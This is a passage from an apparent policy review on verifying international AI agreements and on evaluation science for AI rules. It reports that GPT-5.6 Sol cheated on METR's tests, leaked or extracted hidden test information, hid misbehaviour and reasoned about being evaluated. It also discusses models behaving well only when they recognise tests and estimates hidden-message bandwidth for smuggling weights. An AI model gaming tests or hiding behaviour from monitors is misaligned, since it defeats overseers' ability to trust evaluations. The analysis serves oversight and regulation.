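- **Hardware-dependent methods**, which need rules about chip design: chips that report their location, and chips that report unauthorised use.

Wasil and colleagues give precedents for many of these methods and suggest how a state might evade them. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check states' declarations about their nuclear activities, but a state could hide a data centre's heat from satellites by pumping it into a lake. Cash rewards can encourage whistleblowers, as when three people shared $83 million for reporting the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch. A state can reduce the risk of exposure by whistleblowers by keeping its secret project small.

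In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) start from three policy goals and ask how a verifier could locate AI chips, confirm that known chips aren't carrying out a large training run, and make sure that an evaluation tests the right model. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which later drafted its own treaty.

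For the second goal, they suggest "compute accounting", in which a data centre accounts for enough of its chip-hours that too few remain for a violation. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days, a total of 7.2 million chip-hours, and the verifier confirms how 6 million of them were used. The remaining 1.2 million are too few to reach 10^25 FLOP, which takes 2.8 million, but ten data centres with 1.2 million unexplained chip-hours each could split a run that large between them.

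Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, divide the problem into four subgoals. For the computing that a state declares, the verifier must check that models and their outputs came about as claimed, and that they have the required properties. For computing that it doesn't declare, the verifier must check that known data centres have no unexplained use, and that there are no hidden ones. The paper then describes six layers of verification:

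1. Security features inside AI chips.
2. Network taps, which copy the data that passes between chips.
3. Sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use.
4. Whistleblower programmes.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. National intelligence.

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer could verify compliance by itself if states fully developed it. If six independent layers each missed half of all violations, one violation in 64 would escape all of them. But the layers aren't fully independent. Network taps and power sensors would both rely on trusted computer clusters to analyse what they record, so a flaw in those clusters could weaken both.

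Of the four, this list is the most useful for engineers looking for a project, because it includes research challenges for each technical layer. One is to check whether a scanned chip matches its published design, and another is to detect code written to fool a verifier who re-runs only part of a workload. Baker and colleagues list no such challenges for whistleblowers, interviews or intelligence, partly because their research is unclassified.

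The last list, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It rates types of agreement by whether states could verify them today or after five years of serious effort. Its main proposal combines special verification hardware in each data centre with a separate data centre that both sides have checked and can use to analyse secret records.

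| List | How it divides the problem | What could start soonest | What needs more development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Ten methods in three groups | Satellites, customs data and other national means | Chips that report their location or use |
| Scher and Thiergart | Three policy goals | Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Most technical methods |
| Baker and colleagues | Four subgoals and six layers | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence | Chip features, network taps and sensors |
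| Harack and colleagues | Five families of agreement | Agreements to pool resources | Rules for what data centres compute |

### What works with existing hardware

The clearest disagreement is about how soon states could verify limits on AI training. Scher and Thiergart think that, given a great deal of political will, states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed them very soon. Harack and colleagues say states can't verify rules for data-centre computations today but could after five years of effort, or perhaps sooner.

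Much of this difference comes from how much access they expect states to allow. Scher and Thiergart note that physical inspections can often replace technology that isn't ready. For example, an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre doesn't need chips that report their own location. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst. In their scenario, a treaty covers secret uses of AI by armies and intelligence agencies, so states would be unlikely to let foreign inspectors look around freely. They also assume that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Baker and colleagues address an easier problem because they consider only thousands of chips running for months.

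*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), from the UN's scientific advisers, says that "today or in the near future" it is possible to verify how much compute a developer has and how the developer divides it between training and use. That phrase leaves open whether such verification is already possible, so it doesn't help a negotiator who needs a date.

The sources agree more about the chips. Recent Nvidia chips support confidential computing, which lets approved code run on data that the chip's operator or another party can't read. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. He thinks this is probably enough to start verifying claims about commercial models, but he wouldn't rely on it against a serious attack by the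 United States or China. Scher and Thiergart share this doubt about existing chips, and Baker and colleagues say that states may need to replace insecure ones.

### One scheme step by step

In a working paper, Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, tries to avoid relying on chips that both sides trust. He wants a system that engineers can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1% of the cost of the computers it monitors. It would work like this:

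1. The prover's servers receive requests and send answers through optical fibres. A network tap on each fibre copies the traffic.
2. The tap converts each group of data packets into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from the hash.
3. Both sides receive the hashes. The prover recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
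4. The prover keeps the original data and writes a manifest, which declares what workload each stretch of traffic belonged to.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover has to supply the matching data to a closed cluster of computers.
6. In the cluster, each side uses its own computer to check the data against the hashes and the manifest, and then to run the declared computation again.
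7. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, the cluster releases a minimal result, such as a list of the hashes that passed.

Both sides only have to inspect simple parts, such as the splitters that send the same light down two fibres. A splitter is two strands of glass fused together, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. A processor is much harder to check, because researchers have shown that someone can plant a back door in a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. This leaves the layout unchanged and is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

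Cankaya would put the closed cluster inside the prover's facility, so that confidential data never leaves the facility. Harack and colleagues prefer a neutral site that both sides oversee. Under Cankaya's arrangement, the prover has less reason to fear theft, but the verifier has to protect its equipment on a rival's territory.

Random checks keep the scheme affordable. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 1% of the prover's records are false and the verifier re-runs 300 of them. The probability that all 300 are honest is

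0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

so the verifier finds at least one false record with a probability of about 95%. This is true whether the prover has a hundred thousand records or a billion. To find rarer cheating, the verifier needs proportionally more checks. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks would catch a prover who misreports 0.1% of its records with 96% probability.

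A treaty would have to specify how much cheating is significant, since even 1% of a large cluster is a lot of compute. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 1% is equivalent to 1,000 chips. At 40% utilization, those chips would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations in a year, more than the EU threshold of 10^25.

### When random checks fail

The 95% figure covers only traffic that passes through a tap. If the prover has another 10,000 chips in a building the verifier doesn't know about, no number of checks at the declared sites will find them.

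The prover also mustn't be able to predict the sample. If it knows that the verifier checks only records from the first hour of each day, it can cheat during the other 23 and never fail a check. This is why the prover has to hand over its hashes before the verifier chooses among them, so that it can't later replace a false record with an honest one.

The third difficulty is that the same computation can give slightly different results when rerun, because computers round numbers, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the answer back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips may add numbers in a different order depending on which other requests they are processing, and a tiny difference can occasionally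 change the next word a language model produces.

The verifier therefore has to distinguish harmless rounding from cheating. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a statistical test. The verifier runs the declared model on each recorded input and output and measures how far the output is from what that model should have produced. It then decides whether rounding alone could explain the gap, or whether the provider used another model, a lower-precision number format or different settings.

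Some honest records may still fail the check. If one in a thousand does, a verifier that checks 300 records from an honest prover has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. If the verifier treats every failure as a violation, the treaty won't last long. But if it accepts "technical fault" as an excuse, a dishonest prover will use the same excuse. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem and cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons as a warning against reading too much into ambiguous signs. He says the parties need to agree beforehand on a procedure for investigating failures, but he doesn't supply one.

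A prover could also hide messages in the tolerance that the verifier allows for rounding. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each word or piece of a word could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information. In a cluster of 200,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens per second, that comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

This would be enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. That is a worst case, because it assumes the cluster is fully busy and the prover controls every output. The best remedy is to make the calculations exactly reproducible. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software for this and reports little loss of speed, so this part of the problem may be closer to a solution than the others.

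*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a related scheme that measures how well a permitted computation predicts each output. A better prediction leaves the prover less room to hide anything.

Both approaches limit how much of a secret computation's result the prover can send out of the data centre, but neither directly stops the prover from running the computation. This is a good defence against someone who wants to get a trained model out, but a weaker one against someone who only needs a short answer, such as whether a weapon design works.

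### Hardware-enabled mechanisms

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in an AI chip, or in a device attached to it, that reports on or limits the chip's use. Location reporting is one of the simplest. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. The weak point is the key, because someone who extracts it can answer from a different device while the real chip is elsewhere.

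Other mechanisms limit what chips can do together. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to the outside. If each chip generates 2,000 tokens per second and each token takes up 200 bytes with its packaging, the group needs to send about 51 megabytes per second to serve its users. At that speed, sending the 810 gigabytes of adjustments for the 405-billion-parameter model would take more than four hours. The chips could run a chatbot but would be very inefficient in a large training run. They say this would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the prover's code, though inspectors would have to make sure that nobody added another cable. The limit also becomes weaker as developers learn to exchange data less often.

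A more ambitious design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor next to the AI chip. The processor can save copies of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared workload, or control which other chips the AI chip connects to. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

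Such a processor would handle the contents of the chip's memory, which can include model weights and customers' data that the prover wants to protect. The prover must be sure that the processor leaks nothing, and the verifier must be sure that the prover hasn't altered it. One proposed safeguard is a casing that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. But a state can buy the same equipment and practise on it in secret until an attack works reliably, so Cankaya still wants guards, cameras and inspections.

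Some mechanisms would also give outsiders power over the prover's computers. If a chip stops working without a renewed licence, whoever issues the licences can shut down a data centre during a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. That reduces the risk of abuse, but a government might still refuse to give foreigners even shared control over its computers.

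### Finding undeclared data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals, including all four lists. They find that the proposals focus mostly on chips inside the control system, and less on keeping new chips from escaping it or finding those already outside. They think the search for hidden chips will fail first if dangerous AI comes to need less compute.

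A data centre is recognisable from above mainly by its cooling equipment. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of a classifier for satellite images that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Only four sites were that small, and no state was trying to hide any of the sites in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 chips rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think that a state that tried might be able to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

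At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month. In the same time, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, which is the strictest of the proposals compared.

Sales records offer another way to look for missing chips. According to Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use, researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect much of the rest to be traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper bound on the number of chips a hidden project could have, but it is still a hundred times the number in a data centre that a satellite might miss.

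Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret buildings. This is more promising for new chips because the supply chain is concentrated. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. If states tracked every new chip, a hidden stock would at least stop growing. They would still have to find chips hidden before the agreement began, and more chips could be hidden the longer they wait to start tracking.

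### The Berkeley workshop and the pilot systems

In 2026 about 40 people from companies, universities, think tanks and non-profits met in Berkeley to plan how to build such systems. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, initiated the workshop. Participants mostly agreed that a first working version should use devices that sit outside the chips and that engineers can add to existing data centres, along with a verification cluster that releases very little information. They reported that the field was tiny and short of money and skilled people, and that mainland China had almost no community working on treaty verification.

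Interest has grown since. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met on 17 May to discuss how to produce evidence on AI systems from training to deployment. In July, leading figures at the main AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilots. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system that re-runs computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, using network taps and the *DiFR* test. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a set of H100 servers on which a red team, paid by a government, tries to defeat verification methods. The red team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including failures, which is better than having the builders evaluate their own work. But Amodo builds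 this equipment itself, and its description gives no results from either pilot.

The evidence so far comes from narrower tests and calculations. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of their network device in software at about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. They note that others have built similar traffic filters that run at full speed, but say the complete setup still needs testing. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Nobody in these sources reports a full system that has withstood a determined attack, so Harack and colleagues' "yes" for rules on data centres after five years is still a forecast.

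### Would states agree if they could verify?

People who build verification systems often argue that distrust prevents an agreement. Cankaya and colleagues quote Vice President JD Vance, who said in 2025 that he didn't know whether the United States could pause dangerous AI development, partly because China might not pause as well. Harack and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent, in which new ways to verify missiles widened the options for arms control and eventually made the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible.

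The objection is that a government may want to race even if it could be sure its rival would comply. Suppose a government rates mutual restraint at 3, an open race at 2, and successful cheating at 4. If it has a 95% chance of being caught, and being caught leads to an open race, cheating is worth 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.1 on average, less than the 3 it gets by complying. But a government that expects to win may rate the race at 3.5, and then it won't sign however good the inspections are. In Dafoe's terms, verification makes compliance easier to check and makes being cheated less disastrous, but it doesn't give both sides a strong interest in an agreement.

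Participants in Berkeley raised this objection themselves. They thought governments currently saw more to gain than to lose from faster AI development, and didn't expect verification alone to change that. The case for building it anyway is that a disaster or a near miss could change governments' minds quickly, leaving no time for years of engineering. This is a good reason to fund prototypes, which are cheap compared with the data centres they would monitor, but a weaker reason to expect a treaty.

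The talks between Washington and Beijing have been more modest. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the two governments had discussed a mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but that it wasn't yet operating in mid-November. They also planned to discuss sharing methods for testing advanced systems. Later that month, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, argued in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could expand the scope for cooperation between the two countries.

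At their meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side explained how this would work. States can evidently make such a promise without a way to check it, and this subject is one of the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of work.

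## Evaluation science: making test results usable for rules

A verifier who re-runs a developer's computation can confirm that a safety test took place and that the reported score is genuine, but not that the test was good. A regulator has to use the score to make decisions, such as whether the developer may release the model. Suppose a law barred the release of models that can break into a small company's network unaided, and a developer reports that its model succeeded in 6 of 40 attempts on a simulated network. The regulator needs to know whether the simulation resembles a real network and whether a more skilful tester would have got 20 successes. It also has to decide whether 6 in 40 is too many, because the law doesn't specify a success rate. Evaluation science studies what evaluations measure, how reliable they are and what conclusions they support.

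### Two calls for a science

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, compared the testing of these models to early aviation in *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024). Aviation pioneers first worked on getting planes to fly at all. People agreed on basic standards informally between about 1920 and 1950, and backed them with statistics after about 1960. Apollo Research thought its own field was still near the beginning. It wanted the field to become "ready for law", meaning that people widely agree on the techniques and know what should follow from any given result.

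The evidence it cited was a problem for anyone hoping to write a test score into law. Relabelling the answers in a multiple-choice test from (A) to (1) could change a model's accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and small formatting changes shifted the accuracy of some open models by up to 76 points. Those models date from 2023 or earlier, so the numbers may be very different today.

In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) draw on older industries to call for tests that track performance in real use, measurements that improve over time, and institutions to fund and run the work. Vaccine regulators, for example, collect reports of side effects after approval. These reports revealed heart inflammation after Covid vaccination and led to a warning and a changed dose for males aged 12 to 17. AI developers could similarly compare what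 happens after release with what their tests predicted, and change the tests.

Apollo Research puts more weight on statistical confidence in a result, while Weidinger and colleagues put more on learning from use. A regulator deciding on a release needs statistical confidence straight away. Learning from use is probably the only way to find out whether a test predicts harm, but it takes time, and developers may have replaced the model by then. Both calls followed earlier work on evaluation, and the newsletter *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) welcomed Apollo Research's post but cautioned against repeating what had already been done.

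The survey by Reuel and colleagues contains eight more specific questions about evaluating models, which it numbers 18 to 25. In paraphrase:

18. How can anyone measure how thorough an evaluation is?
19. How can evaluators find its blind spots?
20. How should they allow for contamination, where test material has got into a model's training data?
21. How can they use a model's internal workings to understand its abilities and weaknesses?
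22. How far do such findings carry over from one model to another?
23. How can evaluators scale up or automate red-teaming, the deliberate search for ways to make a model misbehave?
24. How can they evaluate the capabilities and risks of AI agents?
25. How can they do the same for networks of interacting agents?

None of the eight questions covers what score should trigger a legal duty. That is a policy choice, but officials need answers to at least the first three to make it sensibly.

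### Measuring the right thing

A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is supposed to measure. MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, is meant to test understanding, but Reuel and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well correct answers indicate understanding. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025), Wallach, Desai and colleagues argue that AI researchers should borrow from the social sciences when they design tests. They also want people with different perspectives to join debates about what the concepts mean.

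In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators often skip the step of turning a broad idea such as "reasoning" or "fairness" into an explicit account of what to measure. This step is slow and demanding, so the team built AI tools to help with it.

Weidinger and colleagues show what this step involves for misinformation. An evaluator can check whether a model's statements are true by reading its output, but needs experiments with people to learn whether they believe the false ones, and a study of the wider system to learn how far those spread. A rule against misinformation that relied on a test of accuracy would therefore cover only part of the problem. The EU AI Act's phrase "high impact capabilities" also has to be broken down into things evaluators can measure, which is one reason the Act's compute threshold is so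 convenient.

### A failed test may show a weak tester

If a model fails to do something dangerous in a test, it may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the right prompt. Reuel and colleagues conclude that tests of behaviour give only a lower bound on what a model could do. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's best performance.

Apollo Research gives an example from late 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 on MMLU after Google used a new method for combining many answers to each question. With a simple majority vote over 32 answers, GPT-4 was still ahead. Days later, Microsoft took the lead with another prompting technique. The test was the same throughout, so the scores partly reflected the skill of the people running it.

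A rule that a model "must fail" a test rewards developers for testing badly. Regulators could instead specify how hard the tester has to try. Apollo Research suggests measuring how much computation it takes to draw out a behaviour for the first time. A regulator could require testers to make at least as much effort as a plausible attacker would. Someone would have to estimate that effort, though, and attackers may find better methods after release.

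Evaluators could also look inside the model (questions 21 and 22). In 2025 Reuel and colleagues described such methods as largely untested in practice, and any explanation of a model's workings has to simplify them. They also suggest checking an evaluation by building a small model with a known property, such as a hidden dangerous skill, and seeing whether the evaluation detects it. But this won't help with properties that only the most capable models have.

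### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose an evaluator runs 300 independent tests and the model never gives a dangerous answer. A model that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

A 1% rate of dangerous answers may be far too high, because it would allow 10,000 of them over a million requests. Apollo Research gives "less likely than 1 in 10000" as an example of the guarantee a mature field might offer. Supporting that guarantee would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

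The tests also have to be independent. If the evaluator wrote 30 scenarios in ten wordings each, and the wording made no difference, the 300 results contain only as much information as 30. The bound then rises to about 9.5%.

More importantly, the result applies only to cases like those tested. Reuel and colleagues calculate that a model with GPT-2's vocabulary could receive about 10^94 different inputs of 20 tokens, more than the estimated number of particles in the observable universe. The evaluator therefore has to sample from a smaller set. If that set is ordinary requests in English, the bound doesn't cover requests in Swahili or instructions hidden in a web page. The bound is also a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random and needs only one that works, which is why question 23 matters. Red-teaming searches for the worst cases, but in 2025 it took a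 lot of human labour and still missed many failures.

A rule could at least specify which cases the bound must cover. A standard of "no more than one failure in 10,000 requests" is incomplete unless it also specifies whose requests count, in which languages, and with which tools connected to the model.

### When a model recognises the test

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose it recognises nine in ten tests as tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 30 of the 300 clean results are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the evaluator doesn't know which 30.

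There is now evidence for this concern. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and reported "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" (METR, 2026). METR also saw the model cheat and hide misbehaviour. It found this partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and shared such incidents and so would probably notice worse ones. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection.

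Fewer bad results may mean that a model has improved or that it is hiding its behaviour, which is a problem for regulators, who would normally assume improvement. METR says that to tell the difference, evaluators need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which traditional testing before release doesn't give them. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety told IT Brew that training can inadvertently teach models to evade monitors, and that this problem was mainly theoretical until recently.

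### Two coding benchmarks with broken questions

A test can also be wrong in much simpler ways. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. For each problem, a model gets a description of a fault and the code from before programmers fixed it. The model passes if its fix satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three experts review each candidate problem to remove unfair ones.

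*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models hadn't solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

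The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the full set. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. The gap between the leading model's score and a perfect score was therefore a poor measure of its remaining weaknesses.

OpenAI also found contamination. It had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem text, for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

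Broken tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the errors don't simply cancel out. A model that has seen the original fix may know which function name the test requires, so it can pass a test that a better programmer would fail.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew that recommendation as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. AI-assisted reviewers classed 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers classed 249 as broken. The best model had passed 587 tasks (80.3%), but the AI-assisted reviewers accepted only 531, so it must have passed at least 56 that they classed as broken.

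The AI-assisted reviewers classified only about 30 of the broken tasks as easy to pass because their tests check too little. For the rest, the model presumably guessed well or had some knowledge of the answer. The second explanation is plausible because Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

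OpenAI sells the models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people trust. But the audits are evidence against its earlier advice, and it uses results from such benchmarks in its safety decisions. It now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks from scratch, and after the first audit it favoured keeping problems private. Private problems are less likely to leak into training data, but outsiders can't find the broken ones. Question 33 in the survey is how independent evaluators could use a standard dataset without anyone publishing it.

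### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

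P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

The values of a and b come from the model's results. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the probability is one half. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work by itself.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. In one case the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends on what METR does with these attempts:

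| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Suppose, for example, that the model attempts a 16-hour task six times, with two honest successes, two failures and two cheats. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the cheats and 67% if cheating counts as success. Based on this task alone, the horizon would be below 16 hours, exactly 16 hours or above 16 hours, respectively.

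Counting cheating runs as failures may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for finding the answer key. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it most needed. METR considers none of the three resulting numbers robust, and it regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it was using.

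Suppose a law imposed extra duties on any model with a horizon above 40 hours, a normal working week. By METR's standard method GPT-5.6 Sol would escape them, though only just if the regulator used the top of the interval. By either of the others it would not. The regulator could handle this in several ways:

- It could fix the counting method in advance. Everyone would then get the same answer from the same data, but METR had a standard method and still didn't trust the result.
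- It could use the top of the confidence interval. This is cautious, but when the top is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, almost any limit would catch the model.
- It could declare the test inconclusive and order another one with the bugs repaired. The law would have to say whether the developer may release the model in the meantime.
- It could treat cheating as a result in its own right. The Center for AI Safety has built a benchmark for this. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives cheating probabilities from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok.

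For a rule about capability, ordering a new test seems the best response, as long as the rule's duties apply until the developer has a valid result. Otherwise a developer would benefit from having a model that invalidates its own tests. For a rule about agents that leave their assigned task, measuring cheating separately would be suitable. But METR warns that cheating rates also depend on how evaluators word the instructions, so the regulator would have to standardise that wording too.

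METR still didn't believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable expert judgement, but a court couldn't reconstruct it from the time horizon. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

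### A changing yardstick

The choice of tasks, like cheating, can change these estimates. METR (2026) reported that when it adopted a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. GPT-5's horizon went from about 2 hours and 17 minutes to roughly three and a half hours. A legal threshold of three hours would therefore have covered GPT-5 only under the new set of tasks.

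Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. He recommends reading each horizon alongside plots that help show whether it is valid.

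Ecological validity is whether test results carry over to real conditions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites company data like these to argue that METR's time horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

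He is probably right that the horizons overstate it, though the two sets of tasks differ too much to say by how much. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most real work. It compares its horizons to the work of a new hire, not of someone who already knows the project. For a regulator, the direction of the error depends on the rule. An estimate that is too optimistic about office work may still be about right for cyberattacks, where a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded.

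### Who builds and pays for better tests

Better evaluations cost money. Weidinger and colleagues report that a single run of Stanford's HELM benchmark on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and used 20,000 hours of chip time. Older benchmarks ran on a laptop in a few hours. In 2025 Weidinger and colleagues called public efforts to share the work "nascent" and gave two examples, Inspect, a platform from what is now the UK AI Security Institute, and ARIA, a pilot programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

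Shared software of this kind helps reliability by letting different evaluators run a test in the same way, but it doesn't show whether the test measures the right thing. The Future Society has complained that the EU's code of practice requires the "state of the art" without explaining it, and that complaint applies here too. An AI Office evaluator who gets three answers for one model, as METR did, therefore still needs a rule for choosing between them.

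METR has since moved towards harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its evaluations of public models from November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

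Tasks like this are closer to the research work that worries governments, and a model can't pass them by finding a hidden answer key. But the score depends on the opinion of a few experts. A company that lost permission to release a model because of such a score would want to know who the judges were and whether other experts would have agreed.

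## Agendas that expect an intelligence explosion

METR had to rely on expert judgement when it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. Two agendas from 2025 address what people should do in case a later model can. Both predict that AI systems will speed up AI development and that the consequences will arrive faster than governments usually act. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, conclude that the world needs a way to stop AI development. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think a decade of very fast change is likely unless countries agree to slow down, and list the decisions people would then face.

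### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher wrote their agenda for the technical governance team at MIRI, which began moving from alignment research towards policy in 2023. The agenda contains about 400 questions, addressed mainly to US national security officials and governance researchers. Barnett and Scher mark some questions as best suited to the government or to AI developers, and others as too early to work on.

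The agenda holds that companies will soon build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humanity in every strategically relevant activity. It also holds that human extinction is the default result, because nobody knows how to shape such a system's goals. It refers readers elsewhere for the full argument, so it won't persuade someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy.

One agenda describes four ways the world might respond and rates each on four risks. One of these risks is "lock-in", in which harmful values or conditions become permanent, as under a stable global dictatorship.

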